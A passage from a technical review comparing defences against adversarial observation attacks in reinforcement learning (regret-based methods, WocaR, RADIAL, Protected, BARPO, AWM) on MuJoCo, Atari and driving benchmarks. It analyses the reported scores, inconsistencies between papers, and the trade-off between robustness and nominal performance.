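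On intersection-v0, the worst-case policy lowered RAD-CHT's score from 4.52 to 4.50, a loss of less than half a percent. But every other method except CARRL scored more than twice as high without an attack, and WocaR still scored 9.47 under the same attack. Like the Idle policy in the earlier example, RAD-CHT lost little because its score was low to begin with. The percentage lost is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless it is reported with the score under attack.

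The regret agents' lead was smaller on MuJoCo. Each cell below lists the nominal return, the return under the MAD attack and the share lost.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 2,741 → 970 (65%) | 5,566 → 1,483 (73%) | 3,635 → 680 (81%) |
| RADIAL | 3,737 → 2,401 (36%) | 4,724 → 4,008 (15%) | 5,251 → 3,895 (26%) |
| WocaR | 3,136 → 1,510 (52%) | 3,993 → 3,530 (12%) | 4,594 → 3,928 (14%) |
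| RAD-PPO | 3,473 → 2,783 (20%) | 4,426 → 4,240 (4%) | 4,743 → 3,922 (17%) |
| RAD-CHT | 3,506 → 2,910 (17%) | 4,230 → 4,180 (1%) | 4,790 → 4,228 (12%) |

RAD-PPO's return under attack was 16% higher than RADIAL's on Hopper and 6% higher on HalfCheetah, and it matched WocaR's on Walker2d. Under PGD, its return was 1% to 5% higher than that of the best standard defence. Random noise with a radius of 0.15 reduced RAD-PPO's return by 2% on Hopper and 1% on HalfCheetah, while WocaR's return rose slightly on both.

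In all four Atari games, RAD-PPO had the highest or joint-highest score under the worst-case policy. The widest gap was in RoadRunner, where RAD-PPO's score fell from 42,805 to 33,960 and WocaR's fell from 44,156 to 25,570. RAD-DRN did worse than WocaR in Pong, where rewards are sparse, scoring 14 points to WocaR's 18.7. Moving the whole picture differs from the small per-pixel changes these defences prepare for, so the Atari scores partly measure how well protection carries over to an unfamiliar attack.

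### How often attacks succeed and what they cost

The criticism that regularisation makes attacks rarer but no less harmful is based mainly on the strategically timed attack on highway-fast-v0. In this test, an attack succeeds if it changes the agent's action. Every agent scored about 22 when not attacked. The fourth column gives the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | Actions changed | Score |
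|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 4.16 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 0.7 | 6.63 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 0.7 | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 20.1 |

Attacks changed RADIAL's action least often but lowered its score the most. As noted earlier, that row is hard to believe, so WocaR and RAD-PPO make a better comparison. The attack changed about 0.7 actions for each, yet WocaR lost about 15 points and RAD-PPO lost 4. RAD-CHT took the wrong action almost five times and lost only 2 points.

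A regret penalty should produce this behaviour. A car that keeps its distance can make one bad lane change without crashing. But the table covers only one task and what Belaire and colleagues call "an example set" of attacks, so it illustrates the idea more than it establishes it. They also varied the intensity of this attack and of the Critical Point attack, which searches several steps ahead for the most damaging moment to strike. They report that regret agents stayed ahead across all the domains, while agents with regularisation failed more often as the attacks intensified.

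### A2B and A3B

For the successor paper, Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method from different random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes. They added the Ant body, the PA-AD attacker and the Protected defence, which they tested with and without its adaptation between runs. The results under MAD, again with a radius of 0.15, were as follows.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
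|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 3,737 → 2,401 (36%) | 4,724 → 4,008 (15%) | 5,251 → 3,895 (26%) | 5,841 → 3,210 (45%) |
| WocaR | 3,136 → 1,510 (52%) | 5,220 → 3,530 (32%) | 4,594 → 3,928 (14%) | 5,421 → 3,520 (35%) |
| Protected, not adapting | 3,573 → 2,398 (33%) | 4,777 → 4,551 (5%) | 5,019 → 3,887 (23%) | 4,620 → 4,264 (8%) |
| RAD-PPO | 3,473 → 2,783 (20%) | 4,426 → 4,240 (4%) | 4,743 → 3,922 (17%) | 4,780 → 3,647 (24%) |
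| A2B | 3,710 → 3,240 (13%) | 5,192 → 4,855 (6%) | 4,760 → 4,636 (3%) | 5,511 → 3,824 (31%) |
| A3B | 3,766 → 3,370 (11%) | 5,538 → 4,986 (10%) | 5,341 → 5,025 (6%) | 5,580 → 4,071 (27%) |

A3B had the highest return under attack on the first three bodies. On HalfCheetah it lost a larger share of its return than RAD-PPO but finished 746 points ahead because its nominal return was much higher. On Ant it lost over a quarter of its return and finished behind Protected, which had a lower nominal return but lost only 8%. Under PGD on Ant, A3B finished ahead of Protected, 4,418 to 4,368.

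With its usual adaptation, Protected beat A3B under MAD on both Walker2d and Ant, scoring 5,148 and 4,440 respectively. Belaire and colleagues mention only Ant as an exception to their methods' lead.

PA-AD is the hardest test in either paper because the attacker plans over the whole run. The table shows returns under attack, with the share of nominal return lost in brackets.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
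|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 2,288 (39%) | 3,441 (27%) | 3,703 (29%) | 2,567 (56%) |
| WocaR | 2,387 (24%) | 4,148 (21%) | 3,895 (15%) | 2,779 (49%) |
| Protected, not adapting | 2,210 (38%) | 2,331 (51%) | 4,480 (11%) | 3,103 (33%) |
| RAD-PPO | 2,403 (31%) | 4,233 (4%) | 3,864 (19%) | 2,756 (42%) |
| A2B | 2,441 (34%) | 4,393 (15%) | 3,997 (16%) | 2,821 (49%) |
| A3B | 2,580 (31%) | 4,478 (19%) | 4,931 (8%) | 3,205 (43%) |

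Against this attacker, the older regret method, RAD-PPO, has no clear advantage. Its return is within about 2% of WocaR's in all four environments, higher in two and lower in two. A3B outperforms every other defence that does not adapt, and its return is 3% to 10% higher than that of the best non-regret method among them. When Protected adapts, it beats A3B in every environment except HalfCheetah.

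A3B also lost less return than Protected when Belaire and colleagues doubled the MAD radius from 0.15 to 0.3. A3B's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah, to 3,896, and by 14% on Hopper. A version of Protected that had adapted for ten runs lost 47% on HalfCheetah and 22% on Hopper.

A3B had similar leads in driving and Atari. On highway-fast-v0, its score fell 2% from 23.8 under the attack in the MAD column. In RoadRunner, it scored 41,001 under the attack in the same column, compared with 29,090 for RAD-DRN.

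### Figures that do not match

Many rows in the successor's tables repeat scores from the 2024 paper to the last digit but list them under different attacks. In the 2024 paper, RADIAL scored 3,911 on HalfCheetah under PGD with a radius of 5/255, or about 0.02. The successor lists the same score and spread for a radius of 0.1, about five times as large. For driving and Atari, the 2024 paper's scores against the worst-case policy reappear in the successor's MAD column. The papers also give different numbers of seeds and episodes for the repeated scores.

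The group probably reused the older results and labelled them with the newer settings. If it also ran A2B and A3B with the older attacks, the comparison is fair and only the labels are wrong. If it ran them with the newer, larger PGD attack, the PGD tables understate A3B's lead. Which of these happened is not clear from either paper.

Other rows combine new nominal returns with old returns under attack. WocaR's nominal return on HalfCheetah rose from 3,993 to 5,220 between the papers, while its returns under both attacks stayed the same, so its loss under MAD grew from 12% to 32%. Undefended PPO's nominal return on Walker2d rose in the same way, from 3,635 to 5,002. On Hopper, PPO's nominal return rose from 2,741 to 4,128, and its return under MAD from 970 to 1,110. The percentage lost has no clear meaning if the nominal return and the return under attack come from different agents, so the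 returns under attack are safer to compare.

The figures for Protected also conflict. Without adaptation, its HalfCheetah return under MAD is 4,551 in the main results and 3,997 in an appendix. Using the lower figure, the loss would be 16% instead of 5%.

Two missing comparisons matter for Atari. The successor's tables use RAD-DRN to represent the older regret methods, although RAD-PPO had done better in 2024. In BankHeist, RAD-PPO scored 1,301 against the worst-case policy, while A3B scored 1,230 in the column that appears to hold the same attack. The second comparison is with CAR-DQN, a Q-learning defence from 2024. Belaire and colleagues copied its scores from its own paper and warned that they used a PGD radius of only 0.02. If the Atari radius was really 5/255 (about 0.02), the two tests were equally strong, and CAR-DQN beat A3B in Freeway (33.7 to 31.1) and narrowly in RoadRunner (43,286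 to 42,645).

### Spread between runs

A regret penalty does not necessarily make returns steadier from run to run. The spreads that Belaire and colleagues report beside each MuJoCo score confirm this.

| Task and attack | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, MAD | 13 | 519 | 325 | 699 | 275 |
| Hopper, PGD | 31 | 310 | 30 | 152 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah, MAD | 450 | 458 | 4 | 37 | 41 |
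| HalfCheetah, PGD | 129 | 610 | 851 | 486 | 22 |
| Walker2d, MAD | 128 | 1,305 | 426 | 539 | 94 |
| Walker2d, PGD | 3 | 508 | 639 | 516 | 231 |

On HalfCheetah, RAD-PPO has the lowest spread of the methods compared under MAD (4) but the highest under PGD (851). Across the six rows, it varied less than WocaR in four and less than RADIAL in only two. A3B is steadier, varying less than WocaR in all six rows and less than RADIAL in four, although on Ant it varied more than WocaR under both attacks.

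A small spread can also mean that an agent consistently does badly. Undefended PPO had a return of 1,483 on HalfCheetah under the MAD attack, with a spread of only 20.

The spreads in the driving results are harder to interpret. RAD-DRN's score of 18.8 on highway-fast-v0 under PGD has a spread of 24.6, nearly double that of undefended DQN. Belaire and colleagues describe such figures as standard deviations in the successor paper, but two entries from 2024 suggest that they are variances. On the roundabout task, RADIAL's score of 5.33 has a spread of $7\times10^{-31}$ and RAD-DRN's 9.33 has one of $3\times10^{-30}$. These spreads are roughly the squares of the rounding errors that computers normally make when storing scores of that size, which are about $9\times10^{-16}$ and $2\times10^{-15}$.

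These figures therefore look like variances from runs that all ended with the same score. If the other driving figures are also variances, RAD-DRN's 24.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. The ranking of methods by spread would not change, but the differences would be much smaller. Identical scores in every run are hard to explain if the traffic varied, so the 500 runs may contain much less independent evidence than their number implies.

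### How strong the attackers were

In the 2024 tests, the worst-case policy used as the attacker could alter observations only at every second step in driving and every fifth step in Atari. Belaire and colleagues set this limit to avoid constant critical failures, which they considered unhelpful for comparing methods. The limit applied to every method, so it need not bias the ranking. But the attacker had learned to strike at every step, and the tests do not show how the regret agents would perform against attacks that frequent. The attacker had also trained for only 10,000 frames.

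The PA-AD attackers in the successor were trained for 500 episodes each, with the same procedure for every victim. Some were clearly much weaker than the strongest possible attacker. WocaR earned more under PA-AD than under the simpler MAD attack on both HalfCheetah (4,148 versus 3,530) and Hopper (2,387 versus 1,510). If both attacks used the same radius, PA-AD, which plans ahead, should have done at least as much damage as MAD, which does not.

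In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings against each of six defences to measure how much the choice of attacker matters. The strongest 5% of attackers for each defence had very few settings in common, so settings that break one defence often fail against another. Testing every defence with the same settings can therefore favour a defence that those settings happen to attack poorly.

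As in their other 2026 paper, they then ran 2,328 learned attackers against each method and recorded the lowest return. The column headings give the radii.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP regularisation | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
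| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis, their own method, estimates the return under attack by reweighting the agent's completed runs, so it needs no attacker or extra network during training.

These results differ sharply from those in the regret papers. On Walker2d, RADIAL fell to 543 at a radius of 0.05, whereas Belaire and colleagues report 3,895 under MAD at three times that radius. WocaR's HalfCheetah agent lost all of its return. Part of the difference comes from the agents, because Andam and colleagues trained each method without the SA-MDP penalty that earlier implementations had added. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the scores in the regret papers as close to the worst case, either for the regret agents or for their rivals. On HalfCheetah, however, RADIAL lost under 1% of its return in this much harder test, a smaller share than RAD-PPO lost to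 MAD alone.

Andam and colleagues also found a bug in the original SA-MDP code. The code starts its search for the most damaging nearby observation at the true one, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away. The bug made this noise too small, especially early in training, and the search barely moved. Later code built on SA-MDP has the same bug, including the WocaR code in which Belaire and colleagues implemented their own MuJoCo methods. The bug may therefore have weakened both some baselines and some regret agents.

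### Independent tests

No independent team appears to have published scores for a RAD or C-ACoE agent. Andam and colleagues came closest, but they left C-ACoE out of their results because it "did not converge after 2 million training steps". This failed replication is weak evidence against the method because they describe it in only one sentence. Belaire and colleagues have published their code and report training on MuJoCo for only 900 episodes, so the settings may explain the failure.

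The Advis experiments indirectly test regret as an objective. Andam and colleagues trained Advis with three penalties. The first rewards a high return under attack, as maximin does. The second penalises any drop from the nominal return to the return under attack, which is same-policy regret. The third penalises the square of the difference between the two returns. No penalty was consistently best across the three bodies.

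This is unsurprising given the earlier algebra, because all three versions also include the ordinary reward objective. On this evidence, the regret formula itself adds little, and any real advantage of A3B would have to come from how it estimates possible damage.

The largest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), includes no regret methods. It provides a library of 17 robust algorithms, released in October 2026, and evaluates robust methods under 273 settings of disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and other parts of the task. Its methods for altered observations include ATLA, with and without the SA-MDP penalty, but not RAD, C-ACoE, RADIAL or WocaR. Another 2026 benchmark, RoAd-RL, concentrates on observation attacks but includes no robust training algorithms, according to the *RobustRLlib* paper.

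The disturbance a method targets did not reliably predict which disturbance it handled best. ATLA with the SA-MDP penalty, for example, targets altered observations but also scored highest when the disturbance affected the agent's actions. Regret agents have published scores only for altered observations, so it is unknown how they would handle other disturbances.

Belaire defended a doctoral dissertation on this work, *Sequential Robustness in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, at Singapore Management University in May 2026. The abstract describes demonstrations on standard benchmarks and real-world applications but gives no scores. The dissertation would not count as independent replication, and its external examiner, Arunesh Sinha, is a co-author of the C-ACoE paper.

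## Whether robustness must cost nominal performance

The A3B agents kept their nominal returns within 10% of undefended PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, whereas agents trained purely for the worst case can lose more than half. Two theoretical results differ on whether robustness must reduce nominal performance because they assume adversaries of different power. In the SA-MDP framework, there may be no policy that is best against attack from every state. A later framework gives the adversary less power, and there such a policy always exists and is also optimal when nobody attacks.

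### When no policy is best from every state

Zhang and colleagues prove their result with the same three-state, two-action task that showed why randomness can help. The first action earns 1 in states 2 and 3, the second earns 1 in state 1, and the other choices earn nothing. The adversary can make any state look like any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

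| Policy | Nominal value from states 1, 2, 3 | Attacked value from states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Random, equal odds | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always the first action | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always the second action | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |

A policy that is best from every state would have to be worth 100 from state 2. The adversary can show the agent anything there, so the policy must take the first action whatever it observes. But if it starts in state 1, that policy never leaves and earns nothing, while the random policy is worth 50 from there.

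A designer can avoid this problem by choosing how much weight to give each starting state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some policy always maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states, provided there are finitely many states and actions. Their proof covers teams of agents, with a single agent as a special case. If each of the three states is an equally likely start, always taking the first action averages 67 and the random policy averages 50. If every run starts in state 1, the random policy scores 50 and always taking the first action scores 0.

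So designers still have a robust policy to aim for despite the SA-MDP result. But in this task, a robust policy must lose some nominal performance, because only one policy is worth 100 from every state without an attack, and the adversary reduces its value to zero.

### What the ISA-MDP assumption excludes

Li and colleagues restrict the adversary in their intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). It may replace a state only with a nearby state that has the same best action:

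$$B^*(s) = \big\{s' \in N(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(s',a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action value under the best nominal policy. If each state has a single best action, that policy acts the same way at every observation the adversary can show, so its value under attack equals its nominal value. No policy can achieve a higher value under attack, because acting on distorted observations is still a way of choosing actions in the original task. The best nominal policy also has zero same-policy regret and zero best-policy regret, so in an ISA-MDP a designer could use any of these objectives without giving up nominal value.

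The assumption excludes cases where two states need different actions but can look alike. Suppose a car reaches a junction where a sign points left or right equally often. Taking the correct direction earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and a longer route that works either way earns 0.6. An attack reverses the sign.

| Policy | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 1 | 0 |
| Take the longer route | 0.6 | 0.6 |

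If attacks occur on a fraction $p$ of trips, following the sign earns $1-p$ on average, so the longer route is better once attacks exceed 40%. The car could also follow the sign with probability $w$, earning an average of $0.6 + 0.4w$ without an attack and $0.6 - 0.6w$ with one. No training method can avoid this trade-off, because the sign is the car's only information about the right direction.

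It is harder to settle how often real tasks resemble the junction. Li and colleagues prove that every state their restriction affects lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie for the best action, or of a jump in $Q^*$ where the best action changes. They estimate the volume of these states at roughly $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the state, and consider it negligible.

That estimate holds when ties occur at isolated points. If $Q^*$ is continuous, however, the states where overtaking is best and those where hanging back is best must meet along a boundary, and the two actions tie at every state on it. The affected states form a band around this boundary, with volume proportional to $\epsilon$. In a 17-dimensional unit cube divided down the middle, a radius of $\epsilon = 0.05$ affects 10% of the volume, whereas $\epsilon^{17}$ is about $10^{-22}$.

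Volume is also a poor guide to harm. Near a tie in a continuous $Q^*$, a single wrong choice loses little return, so a wide band may be harmless. But at a jump, as with the sign, it can lose a great deal. A strategically timed attack would target such moments, however rare they are.

The proofs also assume a finite number of actions. On a simulated robot, the best joint forces usually shift slightly with every change of state, so the restriction on the adversary, taken literally, would leave it almost no states to show the agent.

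The assumption is most plausible in Atari games, where a slight change to the pixels rarely turns one game position into another. On four Atari games, Li and colleagues' CAR-DQN agents earned nearly the same reward with and without a ten-step PGD attack. The assumption is less plausible for a distance sensor, because a reading that is wrong by 5 metres may describe another possible gap.

Ordinary training aims for the best nominal policy, yet ordinary agents fail under attack even in Atari. Li and colleagues attribute this to standard training reducing the average error, which rare mistakes barely affect. Suppose a network picks the wrong action in one state in a thousand, and these states are scattered so that every state has one nearby. An undisturbed agent rarely meets them, but an attacker can show it one at every step.

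Li and colleagues prove that, in one constructed task, an arbitrarily small average error can leave every state vulnerable to attack, while a small maximum error limits the vulnerable states to a narrow band. They therefore train CAR-DQN to minimize an approximation of the maximum error. On this account, an agent can become more robust by correcting its errors, without becoming more cautious.

### Why worst-case training loses so much

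Many of the same researchers found a large conflict between robustness and nominal performance in practice. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) compared ordinary PPO with a version trained to maximise value under the strongest attack. Worst-case training cut nominal return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d (55% when calculated from the returns), 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

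Each cell below shows the nominal return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, both rounded to the nearest hundred. "Plus ordinary" means the agent also trained on its undisturbed return.

| Training objective | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,100 → 100 | 4,700 → 300 | 5,000 → −200 | 5,400 → −3,100 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,100 → 1,000 | 2,100 → 1,300 | 1,400 → 1,100 | 1,700 → 1,600 |
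| Strongest adversary, plus ordinary | 3,700 → 1,100 | 4,200 → 2,500 | 5,000 → 1,100 | 5,400 → 1,200 |
| KL adversary | 3,700 → 1,000 | 4,300 → 3,500 | 3,600 → 3,300 | 3,600 → 2,700 |
| KL adversary, plus ordinary (BARPO) | 3,700 → 1,300 | 4,700 → 2,700 | 4,800 → 3,200 | 5,000 → 2,800 |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss in nominal performance to training getting stuck. A policy gradient method improves the policy in small steps and stops at a stationary point, where no small step helps. They prove that worst-case training converges to such a point, which may not be the best policy.

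The strongest adversary also makes poor stationary points more common. Attacked value is nominal value minus same-policy regret, so the objective drops sharply wherever a policy is fragile. A robust but poor policy can be surrounded by fragile ones, and small steps cannot get past them to a better policy. In a task with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies led to a low-value stationary point.

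If this account is right, there is another reason to keep the caution weight below 1. A weight of 0.5 halves the penalty on fragile policies, so training should pass through them more easily.

The proofs concern small constructed tasks and do not show that the robots got stuck in this way. Because the theory assumes a finite set of actions, it does not strictly rule out a conflict on MuJoCo. But the scores suggest that much of the loss came from a failure of training. The Hopper agent trained against the strongest adversary performed better when its observations were distorted, earning 3,156 under the critic attack and 2,101 undisturbed. It had trained on perturbed observations, so clean ones may have been unfamiliar.

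BARPO, which stands for bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation, weakens the training adversary. The policy still maximises its attacked value, but the adversary no longer tries to minimise return. Like the MAD attack, it shows the observation that changes the action probabilities most:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi,\mu_\pi}(s_0), \qquad \mu_\pi(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in N(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

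The largest change of action does not necessarily cause the largest loss, so the objective drops less sharply around fragile policies. The full method adds ordinary return to this objective with a fixed weight.

BARPO's nominal return was 20% above ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 2% above on Walker2d, 4% below on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant. Its lowest return under attack was 4% to 154% higher than that of the best of three older defences, SA-MDP regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR. Those lowest returns were measured under only six kinds of attack, and the much larger search by Andam and colleagues suggests that stronger attackers may exist.

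The older defences had also mostly avoided large nominal losses. SA-MDP regularisation scored about 5% lower than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, only slightly lower on Ant, and higher on the other two tasks. The losses of 32% to 72% therefore come from pure worst-case training, not from robust training in general.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to regret. Adding ordinary return to the worst-case objective, without a regret term, brought nominal return to within 10% of ordinary PPO's, or above it, on all four bodies. But it did little to improve protection on HalfCheetah and reduced it on Ant, where the KL adversary worked much better.

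### Choosing a policy after deployment

A designer who trains a single policy has to settle the balance between nominal and attacked return in advance. Liu and colleagues postpone the decision with Protected, which shifts weight among prepared policies according to the rewards they earn. They measure success by the form of online regret that uses the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi,\mu_t) - J(\pi_t,\mu_t)\big].$$

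$J(\pi,\mu_t)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against $\mu_t$, the attacker in run $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent used in that run. If nobody attacks, an agent with low regret gets nearly the best nominal return.

Liu and colleagues prove that when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows both more slowly than the number of runs and only polynomially with the size of the task. This holds even if the attacker can choose only between the true state and one alternative. Their hard case relies on the agent confusing states that have very different rewards and transitions, as at the junction. They suggest that small perturbations in smooth tasks may avoid the problem.

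They therefore limit the choice to $K$ prepared policies, and the agent uses the current weights to draw one at random for each run. With $H$ steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per run is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}} + \text{gap},$$

where the gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. With five policies and 800 runs, the first term is 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 5% would take about 12,900 runs. The agents learned faster than this in practice, finding the best prepared policy within 800 runs on MuJoCo.

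To keep the gap small, training adds one policy at a time. Each new policy trains with an attacker that looks for situations where it most outperforms the existing set. Liu and colleagues also describe an $H$-step task with two states and two actions where any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 0.25. With 20 steps, getting below that gap would take over a million policies. In MuJoCo, however, three policies were enough to beat the older defences.

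Protected with five policies had higher nominal returns than ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR in all four environments. On Walker2d, it scored 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR. These scores suggest that adaptation can preserve nominal performance, but training Protected took about twice as long as training PA-ATLA or WocaR.

Belaire and colleagues' objection still applies, because a car that crashes on its first run has no time to adapt. Low online regret also guarantees less when attacks come and go. If someone reverses the junction sign on every other trip, following the sign earns an average of 0.5, while the longer route earns 0.6. A car that always takes the longer route has zero online regret relative to these two policies, yet on every undisturbed trip it earns 0.4 less than it would by following the sign.

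### Staying close to a nominal planner

Nie and colleagues preserve driving performance in normal conditions by limiting how much robust training can change the planner. Their adversary alters other vehicles' behavior rather than the car's observations, so the results concern the same trade-off under a different kind of attack.

Their system, Adversarial World Modeling (AWM), starts from an existing planner called Plan-R1, which builds a trajectory from discrete movements much as a language model builds a sentence from words. A companion model predicts the surrounding traffic in the same way. The first stage of training turns this traffic model into the adversary:

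1. A label marks each surrounding vehicle as background or attacker, and the model learns to make the attackers lower the planner's score.
2. To measure one attacker's contribution, the system replays the scene with that vehicle relabelled as background and checks how far the score recovers.
3. The system selects one main attacker and adds a second only if a classifier predicts that the pair will do more harm.

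The second stage freezes the adversary and trains the planner on versions of each scene with normal traffic, one attacker and, where useful, two attackers. In the attacked versions, the planner learns to reduce its reference regret, with extra weight on the worse attack. In normal traffic, one penalty grows as the planner's choices move away from the frozen reference planner's, and another applies if the planner's score falls more than a set margin below the reference's. Further penalties discourage safety violations, such as driving off the road to escape an attacker.

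Nie and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, and on InterPlan, which focuses on difficult interactions. In "reactive" tests, the other vehicles respond to the planner's car.

| Test | Plan-R1 | AWM planner |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, random scenes, non-reactive | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, reactive | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, non-reactive | 77.45 | 80.05 |
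| nuPlan, hard scenes, reactive | 77.20 | 78.48 |
| InterPlan, full | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan, long-tail | 34.89 | 40.70 |

The planner improved on hard scenes without getting worse on random ones, but this depended on the penalties in normal traffic. When an ablation test removed them, the score on reactive random scenes fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below Plan-R1's original 90.04. The score on non-reactive hard scenes rose only slightly, from 80.05 to 80.20. Both versions used reference regret, so it did not protect normal driving by itself.

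### Limiting the attack during training

Another way to prevent excessive caution is to weaken attacks where they would make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If a slightly longer path avoids the bridge, the agent can learn to take that path from strong attacks near the bridge. If the bridge is the only way across, the agent learns nothing from the same attacks, because no policy could succeed.

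They therefore allow an attack only if an agent adapted to it could keep a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between nominal and worst-case value:

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each $Q$ assumes that the agent responds as well as possible to the given attack. An $\alpha$ of 0 permits the worst attack, and an $\alpha$ of 1 permits only attacks that do no damage to an agent responding this way.

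This rule also determines when training should favour a safer option. Ignoring a correction term, the agent switches to it when the gain in worst-case value exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in nominal value. If the options are the two policies at the junction, the longer route gains 0.6 in the worst case and loses 0.4 nominally. The car therefore switches when $\alpha$ is below 0.6, which means the worst case has a weight of more than 40%, the same threshold as before.

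In practice, Schott and colleagues cannot compute the best response to every attack, so they use a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. They train a critic to predict the copy's return under attacks of different sizes. A standard gradient attack determines the direction of each perturbation. They then use the critic to find the largest perturbation that satisfies the rule, and sample sizes around that limit.

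The experiments tested observation attacks on HalfCheetah, starting from a trained agent and using three random seeds. Agents trained with a fixed attack size did best when the test attack was about that size, and were poorly protected against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than random-size training at every test strength and also had a higher nominal return. These results support adapting attack strength to the state, but they cover only one simulated robot, and the main comparison is with simpler adversarial training rather than with the regularisation or regret methods.

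### What the comparison itself adds

At the junction, subtracting same-policy regret again gives the 40% threshold, because following the sign scores $1-\beta$ and the longer route scores 0.6. The combined objective is a weighted average of nominal and attacked value, so the regret comparison adds nothing when regret is exact.

The best-supported explanation for good nominal performance is that the objective keeps some weight on undisturbed behaviour, and the experiments are mostly consistent with this. In the BARPO tests, including ordinary return in the objective restored nominal performance without any regret term. AWM had a regret term but still needed its separate penalties. Andam and colleagues found that penalising the drop from nominal return had no consistent advantage over rewarding attacked return directly.

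The comparison could still help in other ways. Online regret gives Protected a standard for choosing among policies when the attacker is unknown. Reference regret can direct training towards attacks where the planner has room to improve, and it may also reduce variation between scenes (Nie and colleagues, Proposition C.9). CCER and C-ACoE estimate damage step by step, so subtracting their estimates from value does not produce an exact mixture, and that difference might be useful.

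An ablation of $\delta$-PPO could separate these explanations. One version would subtract $\lambda$ times the estimated C-ACoE from the ordinary advantage, as Belaire and colleagues do. The other would learn a single value from the mixed reward $(1-\lambda)R(z,a) + \lambda R(b,a)$. Both would use the same beliefs, sampled neighbours and training attacks. Because both give an action the same one-step score, any difference in performance would come from how they carry reward and error to later steps. If the mixed-reward agents matched A3B, then A3B's advantage would come from the belief about the true state or from the mixture, and the separate regret estimate would be unnecessary.

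Each version would need a range of values for $\lambda$, because a single value might make one agent more cautious than the other. The fair comparison is between their returns under attack when their nominal returns are equal. Each agent would also need to be tested with a large search for attackers fitted to it.

AWM needs a different test because its reference matters only when training compares one attack with another. A designer could keep CVaR and the penalties on normal driving but rank the two attacks by the planner's raw return. Nie and colleagues did not include this change in their ablations of the planner's objective. If the score on non-reactive hard scenes stayed near 80, the reference would add little. If it fell towards 77.4, the score without CVaR, the reference would account for most of the benefit of weighting the worse attack.
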